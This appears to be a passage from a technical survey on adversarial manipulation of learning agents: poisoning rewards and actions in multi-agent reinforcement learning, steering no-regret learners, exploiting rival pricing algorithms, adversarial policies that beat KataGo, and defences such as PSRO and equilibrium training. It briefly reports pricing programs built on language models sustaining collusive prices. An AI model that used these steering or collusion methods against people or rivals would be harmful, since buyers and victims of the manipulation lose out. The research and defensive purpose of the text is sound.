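An online attacker sits between the learning agents and their environment. It may replace an agent's action before the environment receives it, change a reward before the agent receives it, or both. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an attack efficient and successful if the total amount of tampering and the number of departures from the target policy both grow more slowly than time. They prove that in some games neither kind of tampering is enough alone, even if the attacker knows the whole game.

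Their example for actions has two agents that always receive the same reward:

| Agents' choices | Reward to each agent |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 |
| One cooperates and the other defects | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0.1 |

The attacker wants both agents to defect, which is the worst outcome in the table. By replacing actions, it can only substitute one of these outcomes for another, so it can't lower the reward for cooperation below 0.1 and has to raise the reward for defection instead. For example, it could turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation in 10% of the rounds in which both agents defect, which raises the average reward for mutual defection to 0.19. But once the agents have learned to defect, they do so in nearly every round, so the attacker has to keep replacing their actions forever.

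Changing rewards would work in this game, because the attacker could leave the 0.1 reward unchanged and report lower rewards for everything else. But changing rewards can fail when actions also affect which state comes next. In Liu and Lai's other example, each episode has two steps. If both agents defect in the first step, they have a 90% chance of reaching a state where the reward for mutual defection is 0.1. Otherwise, they have a 90% chance of reaching one where it is 0.9.

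Suppose the attacker wants the agents to defect in every state. If they defect in the second step, their average reward in that step is 0.18 after mutual defection in the first step and 0.82 after any other first-step outcome. To offset this difference, the reward for first-step defection must exceed the reward for the alternative by 0.64. The true reward for first-step defection is 0.2, and rewards below 0 fall outside the game's normal range. Even if the attacker sets the alternative's reward to 0, it must therefore raise the reward for defection by 0.44 per agent in every episode. Liu and Lai show that small changes to the second-step rewards would not remove the need for this repeated increase.

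Their mixed attack changes both actions and rewards. Whenever an agent chooses an action other than its target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. When the agent chooses its target action, the attacker changes nothing. As a result, an agent's choice no longer affects what happens next, and the target action always has the higher reported reward, provided its true reward is positive.

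In the two-by-two game, the environment now always receives "defect" from both agents. Each agent receives 0.1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so every attempt to cooperate adds 0.1 to its regret. If each agent's regret after a million rounds is 1,000, the two together can have tried to cooperate at most 20,000 times. The attacker intervenes only when an agent tries to cooperate. Here, too, better learners take less tampering to attack, because the bound on tampering is proportional to their regret.

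The attacker does not need to know the game or the learning algorithms. An attacker that knows only what it wants to maximise can first override all the agents' actions to explore the game, then use the mixed attack to steer them to the best policy it has found. Against one standard algorithm, V-learning, this approach requires tampering of order K^(2/3) over K episodes. In simulations of up to ten million episodes, total tampering under the mixed attack grew more slowly than time, while in the two-step game it grew steadily under attacks on actions or rewards alone. All three attacks worked when the target was cooperation in the first two states and defection only in the third.

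### Poisoning through a peer's behaviour

An attacker without access to the victim's actions or rewards may still control another agent in the same environment. The attacker changes this peer's policy so that the victim's best response is the policy the attacker wants it to adopt, while trying to keep the peer as close as possible to its usual behaviour. Mohammad Mohammadi and colleagues called this implicit poisoning in 2023.

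Firm 1 does this in the two-firm market when it raises its output from 4 to 6 to make firm 2 produce 3. But firm 1 cannot make firm 2 produce 7, because firm 2's best response is never more than 6, even if firm 1 produces nothing. An attacker who could change rewards without limit could install any policy. For implicit poisoning, Mohammadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to determine whether a given target is reachable.

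### Redesigning a game

The same methods can serve the players' interests. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) considers a designer who can change the payoffs in every round but wants to change them as little as possible. The players run no-regret algorithms and see only their own payoffs.

The designer leaves the payoffs of the target outcome unchanged and alters the other payoffs so that each player's target action is better than every alternative, whatever the other players do. The players then all choose their target actions in nearly every round, and those rounds cost the designer nothing.

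One of the examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which the numbers are losses, so lower is better. A mafia boss wants both prisoners to stay silent:

| Outcome | Original losses | Redesigned losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the second confesses | 5, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Both confess | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

When only the first prisoner confesses, the losses are the same but with the prisoners swapped. Originally, a prisoner whose partner stayed silent could reduce their loss from 2 to 1 by confessing, but now confessing raises it to 2.5.

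Ma and colleagues tested four games with a variant of Exp3 as the learning rule:

| Game | Target outcome | Rounds at target, T = 10,000 | Rounds at target, T = 10 million | Cost per round, T = 10,000 | Cost per round, T = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | All three players volunteer | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Shared pasture | Two farmers graze 10 sheep each instead of 12 | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
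| Prisoner's dilemma | Both stay silent | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock against Paper | 34% | 88% | 1.7 | 0.40 |

Rock-paper-scissors is harder because the player with Rock already suffers the largest possible loss in the target outcome, so the designer cannot make that player's alternatives look worse. The designer therefore starts with a game in which the target actions are clearly better and gradually changes all the payoffs towards the target's true ones. The players' incentive to choose the target fades, but slowly enough that they keep choosing it. To make the changes less conspicuous, the designer can report only ordinary wins and losses and adjust how often each occurs, which worked almost as well.

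### Paying learners to reach an equilibrium

A regulator or platform usually cannot invent payoffs, but it may be able to offer money. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who observes the players and can only add to their rewards. To steer them to a pure Nash equilibrium in a matrix game, the mediator pays players a small bonus for choosing the target action and also compensates any player who chose it when someone else did not.

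In the stag hunt, the mediator could pay each hunter 0.1 for hunting stag, plus 3 if the other hunts hare. Hunting stag then earns 4.1 if the partner also hunts stag and 3.1 if the partner hunts hare, while hunting hare always earns 3. Each time a hunter chooses hare, its regret grows by at least 0.1, so if each hunter's regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, each has hunted hare at most 10,000 times. The mediator pays a hunter the extra 3 only in rounds when the partner hunts hare, so each hunter receives at most 0.13 a round on average.

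The mediator can offer a smaller bonus in longer games. If the players' total regret over T rounds grows as √T, both the average payment and the share of rounds away from the target fall in proportion to T^(−1/4), so both halve when the game is 16 times as long.

The total payment still has to keep growing. Learners that follow their gradients would stay at stag after a short subsidy, but the no-regret condition alone does not require them to stay. Hunters could choose hare whenever that is an equilibrium given the payments on offer, and collect the money in the other rounds. Their regret would stay low, and any fixed budget would eventually run out. Zhang and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every no-regret learner.

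In games with several moves, the mediator may see only the moves the players made, not what they would have done in other situations. Steering is still possible, but the largest payment in a single round may have to grow with the length of the game, and the guaranteed rate falls to T^(−1/8). At that rate, halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

Payments alone also cannot steer players to every mixed equilibrium, because the players may prefer to coordinate on a pure one. A mediator that can both pay players and privately recommend actions can steer them toward following its recommendations. This lets it reach mixed and correlated equilibria, such as the one in Chicken where each driver's expected payoff is 5.

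### Why other outcomes cost more

At a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating, so the mediator only has to break ties and insure players against one another's mistakes. At any other outcome, at least one player would gain by deviating, and the mediator has to match that gain in every round.

At the poisoned rest point in the two-firm market, firm 1 produces 4.67 and firm 2 produces 2.67. Firm 2 earns 12.4 but could earn 13.4 by producing 3.67. Someone using only payments to keep firm 2 at 2.67 would have to pay it at least 1 per round forever. The poisoner avoids these payments by reporting a profit of 11.4 for an output of 3.67, which makes that output look worse than 2.67. Once firm 2 has stopped trying 3.67, the poisoner no longer has to falsify anything.

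Redesign reaches mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma cheaply because a believable threat of a penalty costs the designer almost nothing once both prisoners avoid the penalty. A designer who could only offer rewards would have to pay each prisoner in every round to stay silent. A regulator who can impose fines can therefore reach outcomes that would be expensive to reach with subsidies.

But a permanent cost does not always deter an attacker. Firm 1 earns 21.8 at the poisoned rest point. It could openly pay firm 2 slightly more than 1 per round to produce 2.67 and still keep about 20.8, which is more than its Stackelberg profit of 18. Firm 2 would receive about 13.4 in total, less than the 16 it earned at the Nash equilibrium, so the outcome is exploitative even though nobody has falsified anything.

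### Checking and filtering the data

Firm 2 could detect the crude attack that subtracts 3 per unit by comparing its current reported profits with independent accounts, but this would not reveal a shifted profit curve after learning has settled. For that, it would have to check the results of its earlier experiments, or try a different output and measure the profit itself. If it produced 3.67 for a while, its bank account would show 13.4 a round while the reports showed 11.4. Checking reports against accounts would not detect leaked exploration, because the reports are true in that case.

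A simple precaution for offline learners is to use the median reward for each joint action instead of the average. In the matching pennies record, each joint action always has the same reward, so its median does not change until the attacker has edited half of its entries. This protects common joint actions better than rare ones. If only four of a thousand records show heads against tails, the attacker can change the median by editing three of them.

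In 2024 Andi Nika and colleagues studied this problem for two-player zero-sum Markov games in which an attacker may alter a fixed fraction of the records. They proved a lower bound on any learner's error and gave training algorithms that come close to it. The guarantees depend on how well the records cover the game, because a learner cannot detect false data about situations where it has almost no true data.

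## Evidence from pricing and auction algorithms

Most of the attacks described so far have been shown in proofs or in experiments with small games. Online shops and advertising auctions are natural places to look for them in practice, because many sellers and bidders there already let software set their prices and bids.

### Attacking a trained pricing program

Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, simulated a seller that manipulates a rival's pricing program. Two firms sell the same good online, production is free, and each firm sets a price between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.04. In every round, both firms see the current prices and choose their next ones.

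The victims were three Q-learners from earlier research, each in a different market. In Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart's market, the cheaper firm serves every customer, and the number of customers is fixed. In Timo Klein's, the cheaper firm also serves everyone, but customers buy less at higher prices. In the market of Emilio Calvano and colleagues, the cheaper firm gets more customers but not all of them. Each victim trained against a copy of itself and then stopped learning.

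A victim that has stopped learning bases its next price only on the two current prices, so the attacker can map its behaviour. The map has a point for every pair of prices and an arrow for every price the attacker could choose next. The attacker starts with random prices and records the victim's replies. Once it has tried every price at its current point, it takes the shortest known route to a point with untried prices. Mapping a victim took at most 1,753 rounds. That would be four to six days if prices changed every three to five minutes, as Uber's reportedly do.

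The attacker then computes which loop of prices has the highest average profit and leads the victim onto it. In Tesauro and Kephart's market, for example, the attacker keeps its price high but just below the victim's, and takes every customer.

Rocher and colleagues also tested an attacker that seeks high but equal profits for both firms, which they call adversarial collusion. This attacker estimates the victim's profit from what it earned itself when the two prices were the other way round. The table gives average profits per round, with the victim's first:

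| Victim | Against a copy of itself | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker seeks equal profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

The clearest exploitation is in Klein's market, where the victim loses its entire profit. Tesauro and Kephart's program had almost no profit to lose, since two copies of it compete the price down to nearly zero. The attack there mainly hurts buyers, by raising the average price from about 0.005 to 0.6. Adversarial collusion raised profits well above the competitive level in all three markets, but in two of them, two copies of the victim would have earned as much in total without an attacker.

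With three firms, the attacker has to map about 16,000 price combinations instead of about 600. It still earned 0.280, 0.238 and 0.277 in the three markets, while its two victims earned almost nothing in the first two markets and 0.132 and 0.167 in the third. Sharing profits was less attractive with three firms. In Tesauro and Kephart's market, an attacker that kept all three firms' profits nearly equal earned only 0.020.

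### Retraining and concealment

A firm whose profit collapses will probably change its program. Rocher and colleagues therefore had the victim retrain against the attacker and the attacker map the new program, alternating for ten steps. In Klein's market, whichever firm had adapted last took nearly all the profit. Calvano and colleagues' program recovered from 0.23 to 0.36 after its first retraining. In Tesauro and Kephart's market, both firms soon earned almost nothing. Retraining therefore works as a defence, but it may have to be repeated and can end in a price war.

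The attacker can try to avoid provoking a response. In another test, it maximised its own profit while keeping the victim's within 0.04 of the level before the attack. Against the program of Calvano and colleagues, this limit reduced the attacker's profit only from 0.363 to 0.360, and the victim earned 0.242. In Klein's market, it reduced the attacker's profit from 0.243 to 0.186. Rocher and colleagues think equal profits would be more stable, because a victim could still notice that its rival earns far more.

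These experiments show that a seller can exploit what a program has already learned, but not that it can influence the learning itself, because the victims were frozen during each attack. Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker could distort its prices while the victim is still training, but they did not test this. The attacker also faced constant demand and a victim that always gave the same reply to the same prices.

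### High prices without an attacker

Pricing algorithms can also reach high prices without one manipulating another. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learners that remember the previous round's prices can learn to punish a rival for undercutting them and then gradually return to high prices. Hartline points out that inspecting the source code would reveal no intention to collude. Even Q-learners that don't remember past prices may charge too much, because they treat a changing market as fixed and misestimate what other prices would earn.

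Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared Q-learning programs with people in the same market. In each round, sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is at most 4. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each. One who undercuts the other by charging 3 earns 180, but if this leads both to charge the competitive price of 1, each earns only 30. Two trained programs kept prices higher than two people, while a program and a person charged about as much as two people. With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one. When most sellers used programs, prices could exceed those in human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. The most successful programs had learned a version of Pavlov, a strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

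Pricing algorithms that learn do not always collude. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) analyses a market in which sellers' prices, apart from their random experiments, converge to the Nash equilibrium. It also proves that a seller keeps losing profit at a steady rate if a rival whose price affects the seller's sales never reduces its experimenting.

Evidence on language models is more limited. Hartline cites a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing programs built on large language models also learned to sustain high prices. ShapeLLM's attacks on other language models took place in matrix games, not in markets.

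Collusion and steering can overlap. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, study two firms that each choose a rule for responding to the other's price and can revise it only occasionally. Suppose there are two possible prices and firm A always charges the low one. Firm B can switch to a rule that copies A's price without losing anything. When A next revises its rule, its best choice is to start at the high price and copy B as well. Firm B has steered A by committing first, and both gain at the buyers' expense. With more prices to choose from, both firms still earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to half the monopoly profit or more.

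### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) proved in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller in an auction can steer a buyer that uses a mean-based learner and extract almost the whole value of the goods.

Suppose a website sells one advertising slot per round to the same buyer for 1,200 rounds. The slot is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, at random. Only the buyer sees the current value. The website can earn at most 300 with a fixed price, which it gets by charging 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

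The buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each value, and each learner chooses between bidding 0 and bidding 1. A bid of 0 never wins and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the slot, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that.

| Value of the slot | Buyer's gain in rounds 1–600 | When the buyer stops bidding 1 | Total payment | Buyer's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
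| 0.25 | 75 | Round 800 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | Round 1,200 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | Never | 150 | 150 |

The website earns 400. After round 600, the learner for a value of 0.5 loses 0.5 every time it buys. It keeps buying because, as in the three-action game, earlier gains outweigh the current losses, so its total payoff for bidding 1 stays positive until the last round.

By adding more bids and staggering their free and expensive periods, the website can get the buyer to buy in every round while leaving the buyer with almost no gain. The website's revenue then approaches 600, the full value of the slots. Braverman and colleagues show that one such scheme works for every distribution of values, so the seller does not need to know how much its goods are worth to the buyer. Later work extended the result to several buyers.

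Whether the buyer in the simpler scheme is worse off depends on the fixed price used as the benchmark. Its final gain of 150 is half what it would get at a price of 0.25, the same as it would get at 0.5, and more than the zero it would get at 1.

The scheme relies on the buyer bidding more than the slot is worth. A buyer that never does this is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. Suppose the website runs an ordinary first-price auction, in which the winner pays its bid, and accepts only bids of at least 0.5 for 400 rounds and at least 0.25 after that. When the slot is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 0.5 to the end, because bidding 0.25 would have won nothing in the first 400 rounds and its total payoff never overtakes that of bidding 0.5. The website earns 350, still more than 300.

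### Bidding rules that limit the seller

In the example, the learner for a value of 0.5 has no external regret, since bidding 0 throughout would also have earned nothing. But if it had copied the learner for 0.25 and stopped at round 800, it would have kept a gain of 50. Braverman and colleagues therefore designed a buyer that also has no regret for not acting as it would with a lower value. In the long run, the seller can earn no more from this buyer than by charging the best fixed price. Low swap regret protects learners in matrix games in a similar way, but by comparing actions instead of values.

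Two papers from 2026 show that a simpler change is enough. The buyer can apply an ordinary no-regret algorithm, such as multiplicative weights, to how often it makes each bid, instead of running a separate copy for each value.

For example, let the value be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the possible bids be 0 and 0.5. If the buyer bids 0.5 with probability q, it should do so when the value is above 1 − q. Suppose the seller accepts only the higher bid. The buyer's expected profit is then q/2 − q²/2, which changes with q at the rate 1/2 − q. The seller's expected revenue is q/2, which can be written as

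q(1 − q) − q(1/2 − q).

The first term is what the seller would earn from a fixed price of 1 − q. It is never more than 0.25, the revenue from the best fixed price. The seller can therefore earn more than 0.25 only when 1/2 − q is negative, which means the buyer would gain by bidding less often. If the buyer feeds this rate to a no-regret algorithm, the seller's total revenue can exceed 0.25 per round by at most the algorithm's total regret. Giving slots away early doesn't help, because the seller can later recover at most what it gave up plus that regret.

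In *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a single buyer in first-price auctions, the buyer's regret and the seller's extra revenue over T rounds are both at most of order √(T log K), where K is the number of positive bids. An earlier method based on gradient steps had a bound of order √(TK). With 100 bids and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the new bound is about 0.02 per round and the old one 0.1. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which the buyer has large negative regret, so it beats every fixed bidding strategy, and the seller still earns more than it should. The algorithm therefore needs low regret on the rates of change, because low regret in the usual sense is not enough.

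*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) covers several bidders and a seller who may change the auction's rules every round. The rules must ensure that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that a bid of zero costs nothing. The scheme with free slots meets both conditions. If all bidders use the method, the seller's total revenue is at most that of the best possible single auction, which Roger Myerson derived in 1981, plus the sum of the bidders' regrets.

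Zhao assumes that each bidder knows how its own values are distributed. Cai and colleagues remove that assumption for a single buyer, who can estimate the distribution from past values. Both methods need feedback on whether other bids would have won and what they would have cost. They cap the seller's revenue in single-item auctions, but they do not make a learner non-manipulable in other games.

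### Auditing sellers for regret

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and a seller that manipulates a rival's program has made no agreement with that rival. Rocher and colleagues note that European law might still apply if the victim realised the manipulation was happening and went along with it, or if the attacker dominated the market. They suggest that regulators could presume it unlawful for a program to maximise its rivals' profits along with its own, unless the firm can justify doing so.

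Hartline and colleagues propose to test a seller's behaviour instead of looking for an agreement. They call a seller competitive if its average swap regret goes to zero. An auditor uses the record of prices and sales to estimate what other prices would have earned, then calculates the regret. Since the auditor may not know the seller's costs, it uses whichever cost makes the regret smallest. The seller doesn't have to reveal its source code, and if it uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, it can pass the test regardless of what its rivals do. Testing only for external regret would be weaker, because a price leader could steer sellers that pass that test to outcomes that are worse for buyers.

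In the earlier example of price leadership, firm 1 charges 3.43 and firm 2 replies with 3.14. Firm 2 passes the audit, but firm 1 fails because it could earn about 0.44 more per round by charging 3.05 against a price of 3.14. A firm that charged 3.43 because it had misjudged demand would leave the same record. Hartline accepts this objection and treats both the manipulative firm and the mistaken one as uncompetitive. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect buyers from high prices, but a failed audit then does not prove manipulation, and a fine would also fall on incompetent sellers.

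The audit can also miss collusion. Suppose both firms charge 6, the price that maximises their joint profit. If production is free, each would gain by undercutting the other. But 6 is also the Nash price for firms with a unit cost of 4, so an auditor who knows nothing about costs would pass them both. Hartline reports that simulated Q-learners produced this kind of false pass. An attacker that uses leaked exploration could also pass, since it best-responds to its victim's usual behaviour.

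The test needs a lot of data. The number of rounds required grows with the square of

(number of prices × highest price) / (lowest probability of trying any price × tolerated regret).

For ten prices, a 1% chance of trying each, and a tolerated regret of 5% of the highest price, the square is 400 million, before constants and a logarithmic factor. This figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and later work relaxed some of its assumptions, but few products sell close to that many times.

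### Evidence from real markets

The field studies show that firms use pricing programs and that prices sometimes rise when they do, but none shows one firm deliberately steering another's program.

The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only where they had competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. This looks like mutual collusion, and Werner notes that it resembles the laboratory results for two sellers. But it does not rule out steering, because the attack described by Rocher and colleagues also requires the victim to use a pricing algorithm, so its effects would also appear only after both stations had adopted one. Researchers could not observe the stations' proprietary algorithms. The attack would produce a recognisable pattern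 of erratic prices for a long stretch, followed by a short repeating loop, but this pattern would not be visible in average margins.

A 2016 study found that about a third of the vendors of Amazon's most popular products used pricing algorithms. According to Werner, 27% of the pricing tools that outside companies offer to such sellers are advertised as self-learning, while many others follow fixed rules. Fixed rules can go wrong without any attacker. In 2011, the price of a book about flies reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon because one seller's program always charged 1.270589 times the price of another seller, whose program also adjusted its price automatically. Rocher and colleagues point out that a rival could have led such a program to a high but realistic price and kept it there.

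Denis Nekipelov and colleagues found in 2015 that most bidders they studied in Bing's advertising auctions behaved roughly as no-regret learners would, so there are bidders whom a seller could potentially exploit. On the seller's side, Braverman and colleagues mention only anecdotal evidence that search engines change their minimum prices over time in auctions with a single bidder. A seller might lower its minimum price step by step to exploit a mean-based learner, or because it had started too high.

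## Robustness of trained agents

The pricing programs that Rocher and colleagues exploited had stopped learning before the attack began. Developers often train and test agents, then freeze their policies before release. Nobody can steer a frozen agent to a worse policy, but its weaknesses remain for anyone to find.

### Best responses to a fixed policy

If the victim's policy never changes, neither does the attacker's induced decision problem, so the attacker only has to find a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the gain from doing so is the victim's exploitability:

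exploitability(π_v) = max_π U(π, π_v) − v,

where U is the attacker's expected payoff and v is the value of the game to the attacker. A Nash equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute the highest win rate that any adversary could achieve against a given agent. Researchers instead freeze the agent, called the victim, and train an adversary against it. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on that maximum. If the players alternate colours, the value of Go is a win rate of 50%, so an adversary that wins 97% of its games shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. An adversary's failure is only weak evidence that the victim is robust, because a better adversary may exist.

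Many strong game-playing agents learn by self-play, training against current or earlier copies of themselves. This removes only the weaknesses that those copies exploit. Suppose sound play beats ordinary play, ordinary play beats a certain trick, and the trick beats sound play. An agent that always plays soundly draws with its copies and beats every ordinary opponent, but always loses to the trick. If the trick takes fifty unusual moves, the copies may never find it.

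Self-play may also cycle, as in matching pennies, leaving the final policy exploitable even when the average of past policies is not. *GARIP* (2026) tests a remedy that uses a running average as a moving reference during training, and measures exploitability by training a fresh opponent against each frozen policy. The remedy helped in games where plain self-play cycled. In a board game without cycles, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, with the fresh opponent winning only 25% of games.

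### Adversarial policies for simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned contact sports by self-play over at least 680 million time steps. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its network. It trained with PPO for 20 million steps and received a reward only for winning.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in a position that made the runner fall over. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it won 99% of games against the adversary but lost 78% to an ordinary blocker, so the adversary had won by influencing what the runner saw. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough.

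The attack was less successful in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses. It worked poorly between four-legged robots, where the attacker has fewer joint positions to manipulate.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers. Even when the runner trained against both kinds of opponent, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, this time by tripping the runner.

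### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially good at their sports, so the attacks might have worked only because the victims were weak. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines possible continuations, with each step of the search called a "visit". The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players.

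The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose the opponent's replies. The adversary started from random weights and trained against early versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely, so the researchers trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule. The second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

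Training the second adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helped KataGo but was not a practical defence.

The adversary still lost to amateurs, so it had found a gap in KataGo's play without being good at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

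### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the updated program with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three:

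| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 version | Victim gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
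| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when its victim had 4,096 visits, but it was trained with less than 5% as much compute as its victim.

A failed attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. In the nine rounds, three of the intermediate versions of KataGo seemed fairly safe from the adversaries trained against them, but the last adversary beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

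To a human, the ring attacks differ only slightly, and it is easy to teach a novice to avoid them. KataGo's networks seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. Training against many more attacks might help, but finding them takes a lot of compute. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while attackers are trying to exploit it. The victim would then be learning again, so an attacker could try to steer what it learns.

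### Training against a population

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, search for new opponents systematically. The method keeps a list of policies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Play the listed policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game with this table.
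3. Train a best response to each player's equilibrium mixture and add it to the list.

In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO's list starts with Rock, it adds Paper and then Scissors. The equilibrium over the list then gives each a probability of one third, and PSRO stops because no response gains anything against that mix. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, PSRO always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. With deep learning, step 3 finds only approximate best responses, so PSRO can miss a hard-to-find exploit, as self-play can.

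In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues trained the StarCraft II program AlphaStar in a "league", a population that included agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of PSRO and league training in the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each method's highest-rated policy and trained a PPO opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. Almost all the policies from two-player training, including those from both methods, were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode, but no method produced an agent that could not be exploited.

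Searches that need less compute could let developers test for more weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks directly for game situations that a trained policy handles badly, without training an adversary. Another method, MAESTRO, varies the environment and the opponent together during training.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Suppose π₁\* and π₂\* form a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and V is player 1's expected payoff. Then for every π₁ and π₂,

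V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂).

The second inequality is the guarantee. No opponent, however strange, can push player 1 below its equilibrium payoff.

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a training method that keeps several policies for each player, two in most of the experiments. In every round, each policy trains with PPO against the strongest policy on the other side. In seven small games with known equilibria, the method found the equilibrium every time, while the alternatives often failed to converge. In Pong, StarCraft II and four robot sports, attackers trained against PATROL's policies won less often on average than the policies' own training partners did, whereas attackers trained against self-play policies won more often than those policies' training partners.

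The paper also states a theorem that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium. The main argument for it is incomplete because it shows only that each policy improves against the opponents it has just trained with, and those opponents change in the same round. With only one policy per player, the method would amount to two learners adapting to each other, which leads to cycles in matching pennies. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is, but they cover only the attacks the researchers tried.

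Even a true equilibrium may guarantee little to the player in the weaker position. In the runner-and-blocker game, one side's policy won only 24% of the time against its training partner. Guo and colleagues say their guarantee does not apply to games with alternating moves, such as Go and poker, and they leave games with more than two players for future work.

### Where equilibrium is no defence

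In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt a player only by increasing its own payoff, which it cannot do at equilibrium. In general-sum games, an opponent may be able to hurt a player without changing its own payoff.

Suppose a victim in the original version of Chicken always plays its part of the mixed equilibrium, staying with probability one third. An attacker that always stays still earns the equilibrium payoff of about 4.67, since the mixture makes both of its actions equally good. But the victim's average falls to

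⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 2 ≈ 1.33.

Always swerving would have guaranteed the victim a payoff of 2. But an attacker gets 7 against a victim that always swerves, so the policy with the best guaranteed payoff is also the best one for an attacker to face.

In the two-firm market, fixing output at the Nash level of 4 partly protects a firm. Its rival's best response is also 4, so the rival cannot profit from manipulating it, whereas a firm that kept learning could be led to cut its output to 3. But a rival willing to forgo its own profit can produce 8, which brings the price and both firms' profits to zero.

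With three players, even a zero-sum game offers no such guarantee, because two of them can work together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from both of the others pays each of them 1. If everyone tosses a fair coin, the game is in equilibrium and each player averages 0. If two players secretly agree to show the same randomly chosen side, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 a round on average, whatever strategy it uses.

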